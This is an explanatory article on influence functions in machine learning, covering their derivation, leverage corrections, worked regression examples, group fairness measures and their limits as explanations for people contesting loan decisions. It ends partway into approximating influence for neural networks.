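# Influence functions: explaining predictions by training examples, fairness across demographic groups, and use in contesting decisions

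## What influence functions measure and why fairness and contestation come in

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model, or one of its predictions, would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in 2017 to trace predictions back to training data. Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, and refuses someone a loan based on the result. The applicant asks which past cases led to the refusal. An influence function assigns each past borrower in the bank's data an influence score, which estimates how much that borrower's record contributed.

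Those scores may be inaccurate, or less accurate for applicants from a small minority than for everyone else. Even without either problem, they may still give the applicant no reason for the bank to change its decision.

### From past loans to a prediction

Each past loan is a training example. It consists of facts about the borrower, called features (such as income, debts and years in a job), and a label for the recorded outcome, either repaid or defaulted. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Logistic regression, a simple and common kind of model, multiplies each feature by its own parameter, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default.

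The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. If the model gave a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and the borrower defaulted, the loss on that example is high. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as low as possible. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that together give the direction in which the loss increases fastest. When training has finished, the gradients of the different examples cancel out. For instance, some records pull the parameter for income up, and others pull it down by the same total amount.

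Removing one training record upsets the balance between the slopes of the records' losses, so the parameters move. How far they move depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. If the average loss curves steeply, the remaining records keep the parameters nearly in place, but if it is almost flat, removing a record can move them a long way. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this part of the formula as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal.

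The direct way to find out what one record contributed is leave-one-out retraining: delete the record, train again, and look at the applicant's case a second time. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters trained on all the records, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for those trained without record $i$, and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on the applicant's case $z$. The leave-one-out effect is

$$L(z,\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z,\hat\theta).$$

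A bank with 100,000 past loans would have to train 100,000 more models to fill in the whole list. An influence function estimates the same list from the gradients and Hessian of the one model the bank already has.

A small example shows how influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example. A model's only parameter is the average default rate among ten past borrowers, three of whom defaulted, so its value is 0.30. Deleting one of the defaulters lowers the average to 2/9, or 0.222, a drop of 0.078. The influence function measures how fast the average starts to fall as that borrower's weight is reduced, and assumes the rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero. It predicts a drop of 0.070, which is 10% too small. With ten thousand borrowers, the estimate would be 0.01% too small.

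In the applicant's case, computing the loss is difficult because it requires a label, and nobody knows whether someone who never got the loan would have repaid it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the label need not be the true one, so an analyst can use the model's own prediction, "default". If a positive score means that removing a record would raise the loss on that prediction, then records with positive scores support the refusal and records with negative scores count against it. Anyone comparing published scores should check the sign convention first. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that statisticians usually mean the effect of adding weight to a record, which reverses the sign.

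### Features, look-alikes and influence

Much of the earlier work on explaining opaque models treated the trained model as fixed. Koh and Liang mention methods that fit a simpler model around the case in question, and others that alter the input slightly and record how the output changes. These methods explain a prediction by its features, for example that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. That can be useful, since an applicant can sometimes pay down a debt. But it does not explain why the model weighs debt so heavily, which it learned from the records of earlier borrowers.

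Showing an applicant the most similar past borrowers does not explain how those borrowers affected the model during training. Koh and Liang compared similarity with influence in a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. In that model, the influence score depends on similarity, the loss on the training example, and the Hessian. The score grows with the loss, so a record that the model already fits easily has little influence, however closely it resembles the new case. When they dropped the Hessian from the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many turned out to do harm when the Hessian was included. In the same way, a past default could have counted in the applicant's favour, and a list of similar borrowers would not reveal it.

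Influence functions are one form of training data attribution, which assigns a model's behaviour to its training examples. Another form, Shapley values, averages an example's contribution over many different subsets of the data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that these methods often disagree because they measure different quantities, a deeper cause than poor approximation. They trained a logistic regression on small images of clothing, a setting simple enough for them to compute each quantity accurately, and the rankings of examples still differed. The effect of one extra training step on an example was almost uncorrelated with the effect that an influence function targets, which is the effect of slightly changing the example's weight and letting the parameters settle fully. Measuring the model's raw output for a class instead of the loss also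 reordered the examples. A bank's report of "the most influential cases" is therefore hard to interpret unless the bank specifies what was removed, how the model was allowed to adjust, and which output it measured.

The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. A well-regularised logistic regression meets that condition, but neural networks usually do not. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences on small language models. They trained some models with and some without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

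### From checking estimates to explaining predictions

The people who invented influence functions wanted to know how far to trust an estimate. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, built on the jackknife, which omits one observation at a time, recomputes the estimate, and combines the results to gauge the estimate's variance and reduce its bias. Jaeckel instead reduced each observation's weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction approached zero. This same calculation gives the predicted drop of 0.070 in the ten-borrower case.

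Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used essentially the same derivative to study robustness, meaning how little an estimate shifts when the data change slightly. Robustness matters because in ordinary least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors, a single bad data point can move the line arbitrarily far.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, returned to outright deletion and asked how far the whole set of regression estimates moves when one data point goes. The answer needs no refitting:

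$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1-v_i}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters and $t_i$ is the studentized residual, the difference between the observed and fitted values divided by its standard error. The leverage $v_i$ depends only on the point's features and is high when they are unusual. A point can be influential because its outcome is surprising, because its features are unusual, or because both are moderately so.

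Cook's example was a set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest studentized residual, but dropping it hardly changed the estimates. Dropping 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, changed them most. An analyst who looked only for the largest residual or only for the highest leverage would have missed that year. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, gave the formula for reweighting a single example that machine-learning researchers later borrowed. Cook (1986) suspected that Hampel's theory could hinder more than help as a foundation for such diagnostics, since it relies on a true underlying distribution.

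Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning, where second derivatives took too much computation and models often violated the assumption of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. They offered approximations that needed less computation, and experimental evidence that the method still gave useful results when the assumption failed. They also widened its purpose. They list finding mislabelled data and debugging models among its uses, and they open their paper with the hope of explaining decisions to the people affected. Nobody had designed the scores for such explanations, so the statistical work of the 1970s does not show that they are good enough for that purpose.

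### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Our applicant may suspect that the model treats people like them worse than others. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make that suspicion precise, and two are very common. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in every group. Equalized odds requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. If approval is the positive outcome, the true-positive rate is the bank's approval rate among people who would repay, and the false-positive rate is its approval rate among people who would default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that credit modellers often call default the positive outcome, which swaps the meaning of the error rates.

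The invented counts below describe three groups of 100 applicants each, on the fiction that someone knows what every applicant would have done.

| Group | Would repay | Approved among these | Would default | Approved among these | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 24 | 70 | 14 | 38 |

Groups A and B satisfy demographic parity, since the bank approves half of each. But the bank selects carefully in group A and no better than chance in group B, so a person who would repay has an 80% chance of approval in group A and a 50% chance in group B. This 30-percentage-point difference is a fairness gap, the difference between groups on a chosen measure. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, observe that such a pattern can arise naturally when a lender has little or no training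 data on one group. Groups A and C satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity. The bank approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups, but total approvals differ by 12 percentage points because fewer people in group C would repay.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as the better criterion, partly because a perfectly accurate model always satisfies it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the main objections. When groups differ in how often they repay, even the best achievable model will generally have unequal error rates, and equalizing them can make predictions for some group worse than necessary. The recorded outcomes may also reflect past injustice, in which case equal error rates measured against them are weak evidence of fairness.

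An auditor can compute both measures from the decisions, the outcomes and each person's group, without the training data. The auditor can then see that people in group B who repay fare badly, but not which past records made the model behave that way. Influence functions may help trace the gap back to those records.

### How the scores themselves can be unfair

A fair model can still have unfair explanations. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. For influence scores, it is how well they predict the result of retraining. A fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups. For example, applicants from one group might get a list of influential training examples that is consistent with the results of retraining, while applicants from another group get a list that is closer to noise.

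Cook's algebra suggests how this could happen unintentionally. In linear regression, the influence estimate of the change in the parameters equals the true change multiplied by $1-v_i$. The estimate is 2% too small for a record with leverage 0.02, and half the true change for a record with leverage 0.5. (Each of the ten borrowers above had leverage 0.1, so each estimate was 10% too small.) Borrowers from a group with few records may well have unusual features and therefore high leverage. They may also matter most for a new applicant from the same group. Whether real data follow this pattern would have to be tested.

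People in the training data can also have a complaint. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that companies and auditors use attribution for data governance, auditing and pricing. A score may therefore affect whether a company keeps a record, pays for it or treats it as a mistake. If an analyst reviews the most influential records as suspected errors, and members of a small group appear among them more often because their circumstances are unusual, the clean-up further shrinks the data on a group that was already small. Scores that are too low for a group would undervalue its contribution.

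Accurate influence scores can also be misused. A bank with a discriminatory model could give every refused applicant a list of real defaults that influenced the decision, and the list would not show how the model treats other groups. Repairs can go wrong too. Suppose the bank deletes influential records until group C's approvals rise from 38 to 50, but the new model does this by approving half the group at random. Demographic parity with group A now holds, but the bank approves 15 of the 30 people in group C who would repay, down from 24.

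Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong, unlawful or unjustified and asking the decision-maker to change it. An explanation helps only if the person challenging the decision can use it to give a reason that the decision-maker has to answer.

If the highest-scoring record on the applicant's list is a clerical error showing a default that never happened, the applicant can point to a specific mistake. The bank might still refuse the applicant after correcting the record and retraining the model, since one record among 100,000 seldom changes a prediction much. If every record on the list is correct and the bank was entitled to use it, even an accurate list gives the applicant no obvious ground for complaint.

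## Computing each training example's influence on one prediction

To list the past loans that influenced an applicant's refusal, an analyst needs the trained model, its training data and some calculus. The analyst first calculates how giving one loan slightly more weight in training would shift the minimum of the average loss. Removing the loan is a larger change in weight, in the opposite direction.

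### From a small extra weight to a score

Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the training records and $R(\theta)$ for their average loss:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(z_j,\theta).$$

Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make $R$ as small as possible. Now give record $i$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and call the new minimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,\{R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)\}.$$

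Every record already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes record $i$ altogether.

At a minimum the gradient, written $\nabla$, is zero. The new parameters therefore satisfy

$$0=\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon).$$

This equation involves gradients at the unknown point $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$. For a small $\varepsilon$ that point is close to $\hat\theta$, so each gradient is roughly its value at $\hat\theta$ plus its rate of change times the distance moved. Let $\Delta=\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta$ be the movement, $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on record $i$ at $\hat\theta$, and $H$ the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. Then

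$$0\approx\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon g_i+\left(H+\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta)\right)\Delta.$$

Two terms drop out. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ was the original minimum. The product $\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta)\,\Delta$ is tiny because $\Delta$ is itself about as small as $\varepsilon$, which makes the product about as small as $\varepsilon^2$. Solving what remains gives $\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i$, or as a derivative

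$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}g_i.$$

The minus sign is there because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss on record $i$, whereas extra weight on the record moves the parameters the other way, towards a better fit to it.

Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ turns this into an estimate of what removal does to the parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i.$$

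The last step goes from the parameters to the applicant's case $z$. By the chain rule, a small movement of the parameters changes the loss on $z$ by the gradient of that loss times the movement. The influence score of record $i$ for case $z$ is therefore

$$s_i(z)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i\;\approx\;L(z,\hat\theta_{-i})-L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\top$ means that the two lists of numbers on either side of $H^{-1}$ combine into a single number.

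As before, a positive score means that removing the record should raise the loss on the case. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same sign convention, while Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, use the opposite one. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, also use the sign convention used here. They take the loss on the label that the model predicted, as the bank's analyst would, so removing a record with a positive score should make the model less confident in its decision. But they also rescale the scores to have mean zero and standard deviation one across the training set, so a score of 2 marks a record two standard deviations above the mean, not a predicted change in loss.

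The analyst first computes the vector $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which is the same for every training record, and then combines it with each record's gradient. For a logistic regression with 50 parameters and 100,000 past loans, the Hessian is a 50-by-50 table of numbers. Building and inverting it takes about $np^2+p^3$ operations, where $n$ is the number of loans and $p$ is the number of parameters. An ordinary laptop can do the roughly 250 million operations needed here in seconds, and the bank can reuse the inverse for the next applicant. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the table is too large to store, so analysts have to approximate.

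### What the derivation assumes

Dropping $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is valid only if training reached the minimum. If training stopped early, the records' gradients don't yet sum to zero, and more training alone would have produced some of the predicted movement.

Expanding the gradients requires a loss with two derivatives. The loss of a linear support vector machine, a type of classifier, has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. When Koh and Liang trained one to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the influence scores greatly overestimated the effect of removing a training image. They then kept the same trained model and recomputed the scores with the corner slightly rounded off. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes rose to 0.95. So a violation of this condition can be fixed, at least when the analyst knows where the corner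 is.

Inverting $H$ requires a strictly convex average loss, one that curves upwards in every direction. Logistic regression doesn't meet this condition if, for example, the bank's data contain both monthly and annual income, because raising one parameter and lowering the other can leave every prediction unchanged. The loss is then flat in that direction, so it has many equally good minima and $H$ has no inverse. Analysts usually fix this with regularization, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss. The penalty curves upwards everywhere, so it restores a single minimum.

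Strict convexity and completed training guarantee accuracy only for the rate at which the parameters start to change as a record's weight is reduced. That rate can change before the weight reaches zero, as with the ten borrowers, so Han and colleagues slightly overstate the convex case when they treat these conditions as a guarantee of accurate scores.

### Logistic regression

For logistic regression the formula is short enough to read. Code the two labels as $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and let $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the function that converts a sum into a probability. The model gives label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^{\top}x)$, where $x$ is the list of features. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, and its gradient on record $i$ is

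$$g_i=-\sigma(-y_i\hat\theta^{\top}x_i)\,y_i x_i.$$

Here $\sigma(-y_i\hat\theta^{\top}x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so it measures the error on the record. Substituting the gradients into the score gives, for a case with features $x$ and label $y$,

$$s_i(z)=\frac{1}{n}\;y\,y_i\;\sigma(-y\hat\theta^{\top}x)\;\sigma(-y_i\hat\theta^{\top}x_i)\;x^{\top}H^{-1}x_i,$$

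$$H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma(\hat\theta^{\top}x_j)\,\sigma(-\hat\theta^{\top}x_j)\,x_jx_j^{\top}.$$

Koh and Liang give the same expression with the opposite sign and without the factor $1/n$.

A training record has more influence when the model's error on it is large. Suppose the model gives a past borrower a 95% chance of repaying. The error is 0.05 if the borrower repaid and 0.95 if they defaulted, so with the same features, the default has 19 times the influence of the repayment.

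The error on the applicant's own case, $\sigma(-y\hat\theta^{\top}x)$, is the same for every record on the list, so it changes the size of the scores but not their order. The size matters when comparing applicants. If the analyst uses the predicted label, a refusal predicted with 51% probability has an error of 0.49, and one predicted with 99% probability has an error of 0.01. All else equal, the first applicant's scores are 49 times larger. A bank that used a single cut-off for "influential" records would therefore give some applicants long lists and others empty ones.

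The factor $x^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$ measures how much the case and the record have in common, giving more weight to features on which the model has little other data. Suppose a model's only features are occupations, with one parameter for each, and that 50,000 of the 100,000 past borrowers are office workers and 1,000 are fishers, with the same default rate in both occupations. The factor is then zero unless the applicant and the past borrower share an occupation. When they do, it is inversely proportional to the number of past borrowers in that occupation, because each record is a larger share of the data that determines the parameter when there are fewer of them. If the model makes the same error on both records, one fisher's record therefore has 50 times as much influence on a fisher's application as one office worker's record has on an office worker's.

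Records that the model fits badly and records with rare features therefore tend to fill the top of the list. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) argue that the top-scoring examples often make poor explanations because they are outliers or mislabelled. Their alternative ranks a record by its influence on the case relative to its effect on the model as a whole, which lowers the rank of records that affect every prediction. The examples it selected were more intuitive. But this ranking no longer predicts which single removal would change the decision most, so an applicant looking for a damaging clerical error may prefer the original.

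### A line through three points

A regression with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Fit the line $y=\theta x$ to the points (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 4) by least squares, taking half the squared error as the loss. The best slope is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1\cdot1+2\cdot1+3\cdot4}{1^2+2^2+3^2}=\frac{15}{14}\approx1.071,$$

and the prediction at $x=2$ is $15/7$, or about 2.143.

The residual $e_i=y_i-\hat\theta x_i$ is the observed value minus the fitted one, and the gradient for a point is $-x_ie_i$. The Hessian is the average of the squared $x$ values, $14/3$, so multiplying by $\frac1n H^{-1}$ is the same as dividing by 14. For the point (3, 4), the residual is $4-45/14=11/14$ and the gradient is $-33/14$. Removing the point should change the slope by $-33/196$, or $-0.168$, and the prediction at $x=2$ by twice that, $-0.337$.

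Retraining is also easy. Without (3, 4), the best slope is $(1+2)/(1+4)=0.6$ and the prediction falls to 1.2, a change of $-0.943$. The same calculations for all three points give:

| Removed point | Residual | Leverage | Estimated change in prediction | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.071 | 0.071 | +0.010 | +0.011 |
| (2, 1) | −1.143 | 0.286 | +0.327 | +0.457 |
| (3, 4) | +0.786 | 0.643 | −0.337 | −0.943 |

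Every estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, by 7% for (1, 1), 29% for (2, 1) and 64% for (3, 4). The estimates for (2, 1) and (3, 4) are about equal in magnitude, although (3, 4) actually matters twice as much. The three estimates also add up to zero, as they must whenever the gradients cancel at the minimum. The actual changes don't have to add up to zero, and their sum is −0.475.

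These figures are changes in the prediction. Turning them into scores requires an outcome at $x=2$. Using the model's own prediction as that outcome would make the squared error, its gradient and every score zero. (A classifier avoids this problem because it predicts a definite label, such as "default", but always gives that label a probability below 100%.) Suppose the outcome at $x=2$ is 3. The scores are then −0.009 for (1, 1), −0.280 for (2, 1) and +0.289 for (3, 4), and retraining changes the loss by −0.009, −0.287 and +1.253.

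The score for (2, 1) now looks accurate, partly by luck. The formula treats both the parameters and the loss as if they changed at a constant rate. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) sets out these two approximations separately. Removing (2, 1) moves the prediction further than the formula estimates, which on its own should lower the loss by more. But the loss also flattens out as the prediction nears 3, so the two errors almost cancel, whereas for (3, 4) they add together.

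### Why the estimate falls short

The shortfalls of 7%, 29% and 64% equal the leverages in the table, as Cook's algebra requires. They come from the term that the derivation dropped. The product $\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta)\,\Delta$ is negligible for a tiny $\varepsilon$, but removal sets $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$, which isn't tiny if $n$ is 3. Keeping the term gives

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx\left(nH-\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta)\right)^{-1}g_i.$$

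This is a single step of Newton's method, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. It differs from the influence function only in leaving the removed record out of the Hessian. In least squares the loss is itself quadratic, so the step gives exactly the parameters that retraining without the record would give.

Write $A=nH=\sum_j x_jx_j^{\top}$, and let $v_i=x_i^{\top}A^{-1}x_i$ be the leverage of record $i$. The record's own second derivative is $x_ix_i^{\top}$. Multiplying out,

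$$\left(A-x_ix_i^{\top}\right)A^{-1}x_i=x_i-x_i\left(x_i^{\top}A^{-1}x_i\right)=(1-v_i)\,x_i,$$

and therefore $(A-x_ix_i^{\top})^{-1}x_i=A^{-1}x_i/(1-v_i)$. Since the gradient is $-e_ix_i$, the exact change is

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=\frac{-A^{-1}x_ie_i}{1-v_i}=\frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1-v_i}.$$

With one feature and no intercept, the leverage of a point is $x_i^2/14$, which is $9/14$ for the point (3, 4). Dividing the influence estimate for that point, −0.337, by $1 - 9/14 = 5/14$ gives −0.943, the change found by retraining.

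A high-leverage point also has a deceptively small residual, because it pulls the fitted line towards itself. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, derives the residual the point would have if the line were fitted without it, which is $e_i/(1-v_i)$. The line fitted to all three points misses (3, 4) by only 0.786, but the line fitted to the other two misses it by 2.2. The influence function uses the smaller residual, so it underestimates how much the point matters.

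How often this matters depends on how high the leverages are. The same textbook proves that they lie between 0 and 1 and average $p/n$. With 50 parameters and 100,000 loans, the average is 0.0005, so a typical estimate would be only 0.05% too small. A few records can still have leverage near 1, however. In a regression with an intercept, leverage rises with the distance of a record's features from the centre of the data.

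Uneven shortfalls in the estimates can also put the records in the wrong order. If the third outcome in the example is 3.6 instead of 4, the estimated changes are +0.278 for removing (2, 1) and −0.276 for removing (3, 3.6), so (2, 1) has the slightly larger estimate. Retraining gives +0.389 and −0.771, so removing (3, 3.6) actually has the larger effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that influence scores can pick the wrong top example in linear regression in this way. They present this as a correction to the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models. They also point out that a high overall correlation between scores and actual effects offers little reassurance, because the failures occur at the extreme points, which are often the ones an analyst is looking for.

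For logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divide each score by $1-v_i$ with a modified leverage,

$$v_i=\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_i^{\top}(nH)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the model's probability for the record. A record that the model is almost certain about has low leverage even if its features are strange, because $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is then close to zero. The correction isn't exact here, since the curvature of the logistic loss changes as the parameters move, but it costs almost nothing extra to compute. On image, sound and text data, the corrected estimates lay close to the results of retraining while the plain ones were typically too small. The two agreed when there were many more examples than parameters or when regularization was strong.

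Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with twice as many parameters as training examples. Under weak regularization, the rank correlation with the true effects was about 0.88 for the plain scores and about 1.00 for scores corrected for leverage. Under strong regularization, both sets of scores ranked the examples perfectly. A correlation of 0.88 in such an unfavourable setting suggests that leverage distorts the sizes of the scores more than their order.

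In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with normally distributed features and far more examples ($n$) than parameters ($p$). When one example is removed, the Newton step's typical error is roughly proportional to $p/n^2$, and the gap between the Newton step and the influence function is roughly proportional to $p^{3/2}/n^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the Newton step would be about ten times as accurate as the influence function with 100 parameters. Both the error and the gap shrink quickly as $n$ grows, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters for most of a large bank's records.

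In an early test, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to recognise ten handwritten digits, using 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters, and picked a test image that it got wrong. They took the 500 training images with the largest scores, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. Low leverage helps to explain this result, because the model had about seven images per parameter and some regularization, both of which keep leverage down. However, high leverage makes scores too low, and the test would have missed the worst of these errors because an image whose score was much too low would not have been among the 500.

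### A record's influence on itself

An analyst can also use a training record as the case, and estimate how much the loss on it would rise if the model had never seen it. This self-influence is

$$s_i(z_i)=\frac{1}{n}\,g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

A record's self-influence is never negative, because $H$ is positive definite. In least squares it equals $e_i^2v_i$, the squared residual times the leverage. Self-influence is high when the model fits a record badly even though the record has pulled the fit towards itself.

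A bank can compute self-influence without an applicant or test data, so it could use it to check its records before anyone complains. Koh and Liang tested this kind of check on a spam filter. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a reviewer who checks emails one at a time and corrects any wrong label. Checking in order of self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails, and far fewer than checking at random. The result held over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

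Randomly flipped labels are fairly easy to detect, however, because each one contradicts the correctly labelled emails around it. If a branch of the bank had recorded every late payment as a default for years, the model would have learned to predict those labels, and neither the records' loss nor their self-influence would stand out. Copies cause a similar problem. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that near-duplicates in the training data of a small language model sharply reduced self-influence, even though the model had memorized the duplicated text almost word for word. Removing one copy changes little while another remains, so the check could also miss a false default that a clerk entered twice.

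### Changing a label instead of removing a record

An applicant who finds a false default in the data will want the bank to correct the record, not delete it. The derivation covers this with one change: take the weight $1/n$ away from the record with its old label $y_i$ and give it to the same record with the new label $y_i'$. The estimated change in the parameters is

$$-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\left(\nabla L(x_i,y_i',\hat\theta)-\nabla L(x_i,y_i,\hat\theta)\right).$$

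It is worth checking the sign when programming this. Koh and Liang give the correct derivative but print one version of the approximation with the sign reversed, and *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) omits the minus sign.

*DIVINE* (2021) shows that in logistic regression the difference between the two gradients is $y_ix_i$. It does not depend on the model's error on the record, because the probabilities of the two labels add up to one. The estimated effect of flipping a label is therefore the estimated effect of removing the record divided by the model's error on it. For example, if a borrower repaid and the model gave a 95% chance of repayment, the error is 0.05, so removing the record would have a twentieth of the effect of relabelling it as a default. If the borrower had defaulted despite the same prediction, the error would be 0.95, and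 removing the record would have almost the same effect as relabelling it as repaid.

Leverage also causes less error when estimating the effect of relabelling. In least squares and logistic regression, the second derivative of a record's loss depends on its features and not on its label, so relabelling leaves the Hessian at $\hat\theta$ unchanged. In least squares the estimate is then exact. Lowering the third outcome in the example from 4 to 3.6 should change the slope by $3\times(-0.4)/14=-0.086$, from 1.071 to 0.986, and refitting gives the same result.

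Yang and colleagues tested the logistic version on real loan data. Their algorithm adds up the estimated effects of relabelling individual training loans, starting with the largest, until the total would reverse the model's decision on a test case. It found such a set for 61% of the test cases. When they changed the labels and retrained, the decision reversed in 80% of those cases. In the other 20%, estimation errors that are negligible for one label evidently added up over the set, or mattered because the total only just crossed the threshold.

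### Four children in a hospital dataset

One of Koh and Liang's case studies resembles the applicant's situation. A model makes bad predictions for a small group, and an analyst wants to know which training records are responsible. Koh and Liang used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features per patient, such as age, length of stay and test results.

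Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of them had returned to hospital. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 4 children, 3 of whom had returned. The model trained on the remaining patients made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set.

They first looked for the cause in the model's parameters, as an analyst might. The parameter for being a child did not stand out, since 14 other features had larger parameters. It reflects what the model learned about children but doesn't show that the model learned this from four patients.

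They then picked one misjudged child at random and computed the influence of every training record on that prediction. The four children had the largest scores in magnitude, 30 to 40 times those of the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned to hospital had a strongly positive score, so removing that record would have made the error worse. The three who had returned had strongly negative scores. These signs are for the true label and would be reversed for the label that the model predicted. Koh and Liang also estimated how small changes to the four children's features would affect the scores, and the feature marking them as children accounted for a large part of the effect.

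This result is unsurprising given the logistic formula. The test child and the four training children share a feature that almost no other record has, so little else in the data constrains that feature's parameter. The true effects were probably even larger. Without regularization, the four children's leverages would average at least one quarter, because these four records alone determine one parameter, and plain scores would underestimate the true effects by about the same proportion.

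The case is weaker evidence that influence scores can diagnose a real model than the figure of 30 to 40 suggests. Koh and Liang had planted the fault and knew which four records to look for. They report scores for only one child and one model, and don't compare them with the scores before the deletion. All 24 children would probably have stood out then too, since 24 patients in 20,000 is still very few. High scores on a few records are useful for showing that a prediction depends on little data, but they don't establish that anything is wrong with the records.

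In this case, all four records described real children correctly. The problem was the 20 missing records, and a missing record has no score. To find it, an analyst would have to notice that the records at the top of the list were all of children, count the children in the data, and ask where the rest were. Deleting the four records as errors would leave the model with no data on children.

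## Approximating influence in neural networks

Suppose the bank replaces its logistic regression with a neural network, which passes an applicant's features through several layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of parameters, called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The influence score is still $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$. Standard software still computes the gradients, but the Hessian $H$ causes problems.

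A network with a million parameters is small by current standards, but its Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. With 100,000 past loans, inverting it directly takes $np^2+p^3$ operations, or about $10^{18}$, which is more than four billion times as many as the logistic regression with 50 parameters needed.

More computing power alone would not make the influence formula reliable for neural networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a network often has more parameters than the data can determine, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid fitting accidents of the training data. The loss can then curve downwards in some directions, and in those directions the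 formula finds a maximum instead of a minimum.

### Solving for one vector at a time

The score requires only the vector $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ for the applicant's case, not the whole inverse. An analyst can find this vector using Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Software can compute it for one record without writing down $H$, using roughly as much computation as a gradient requires.

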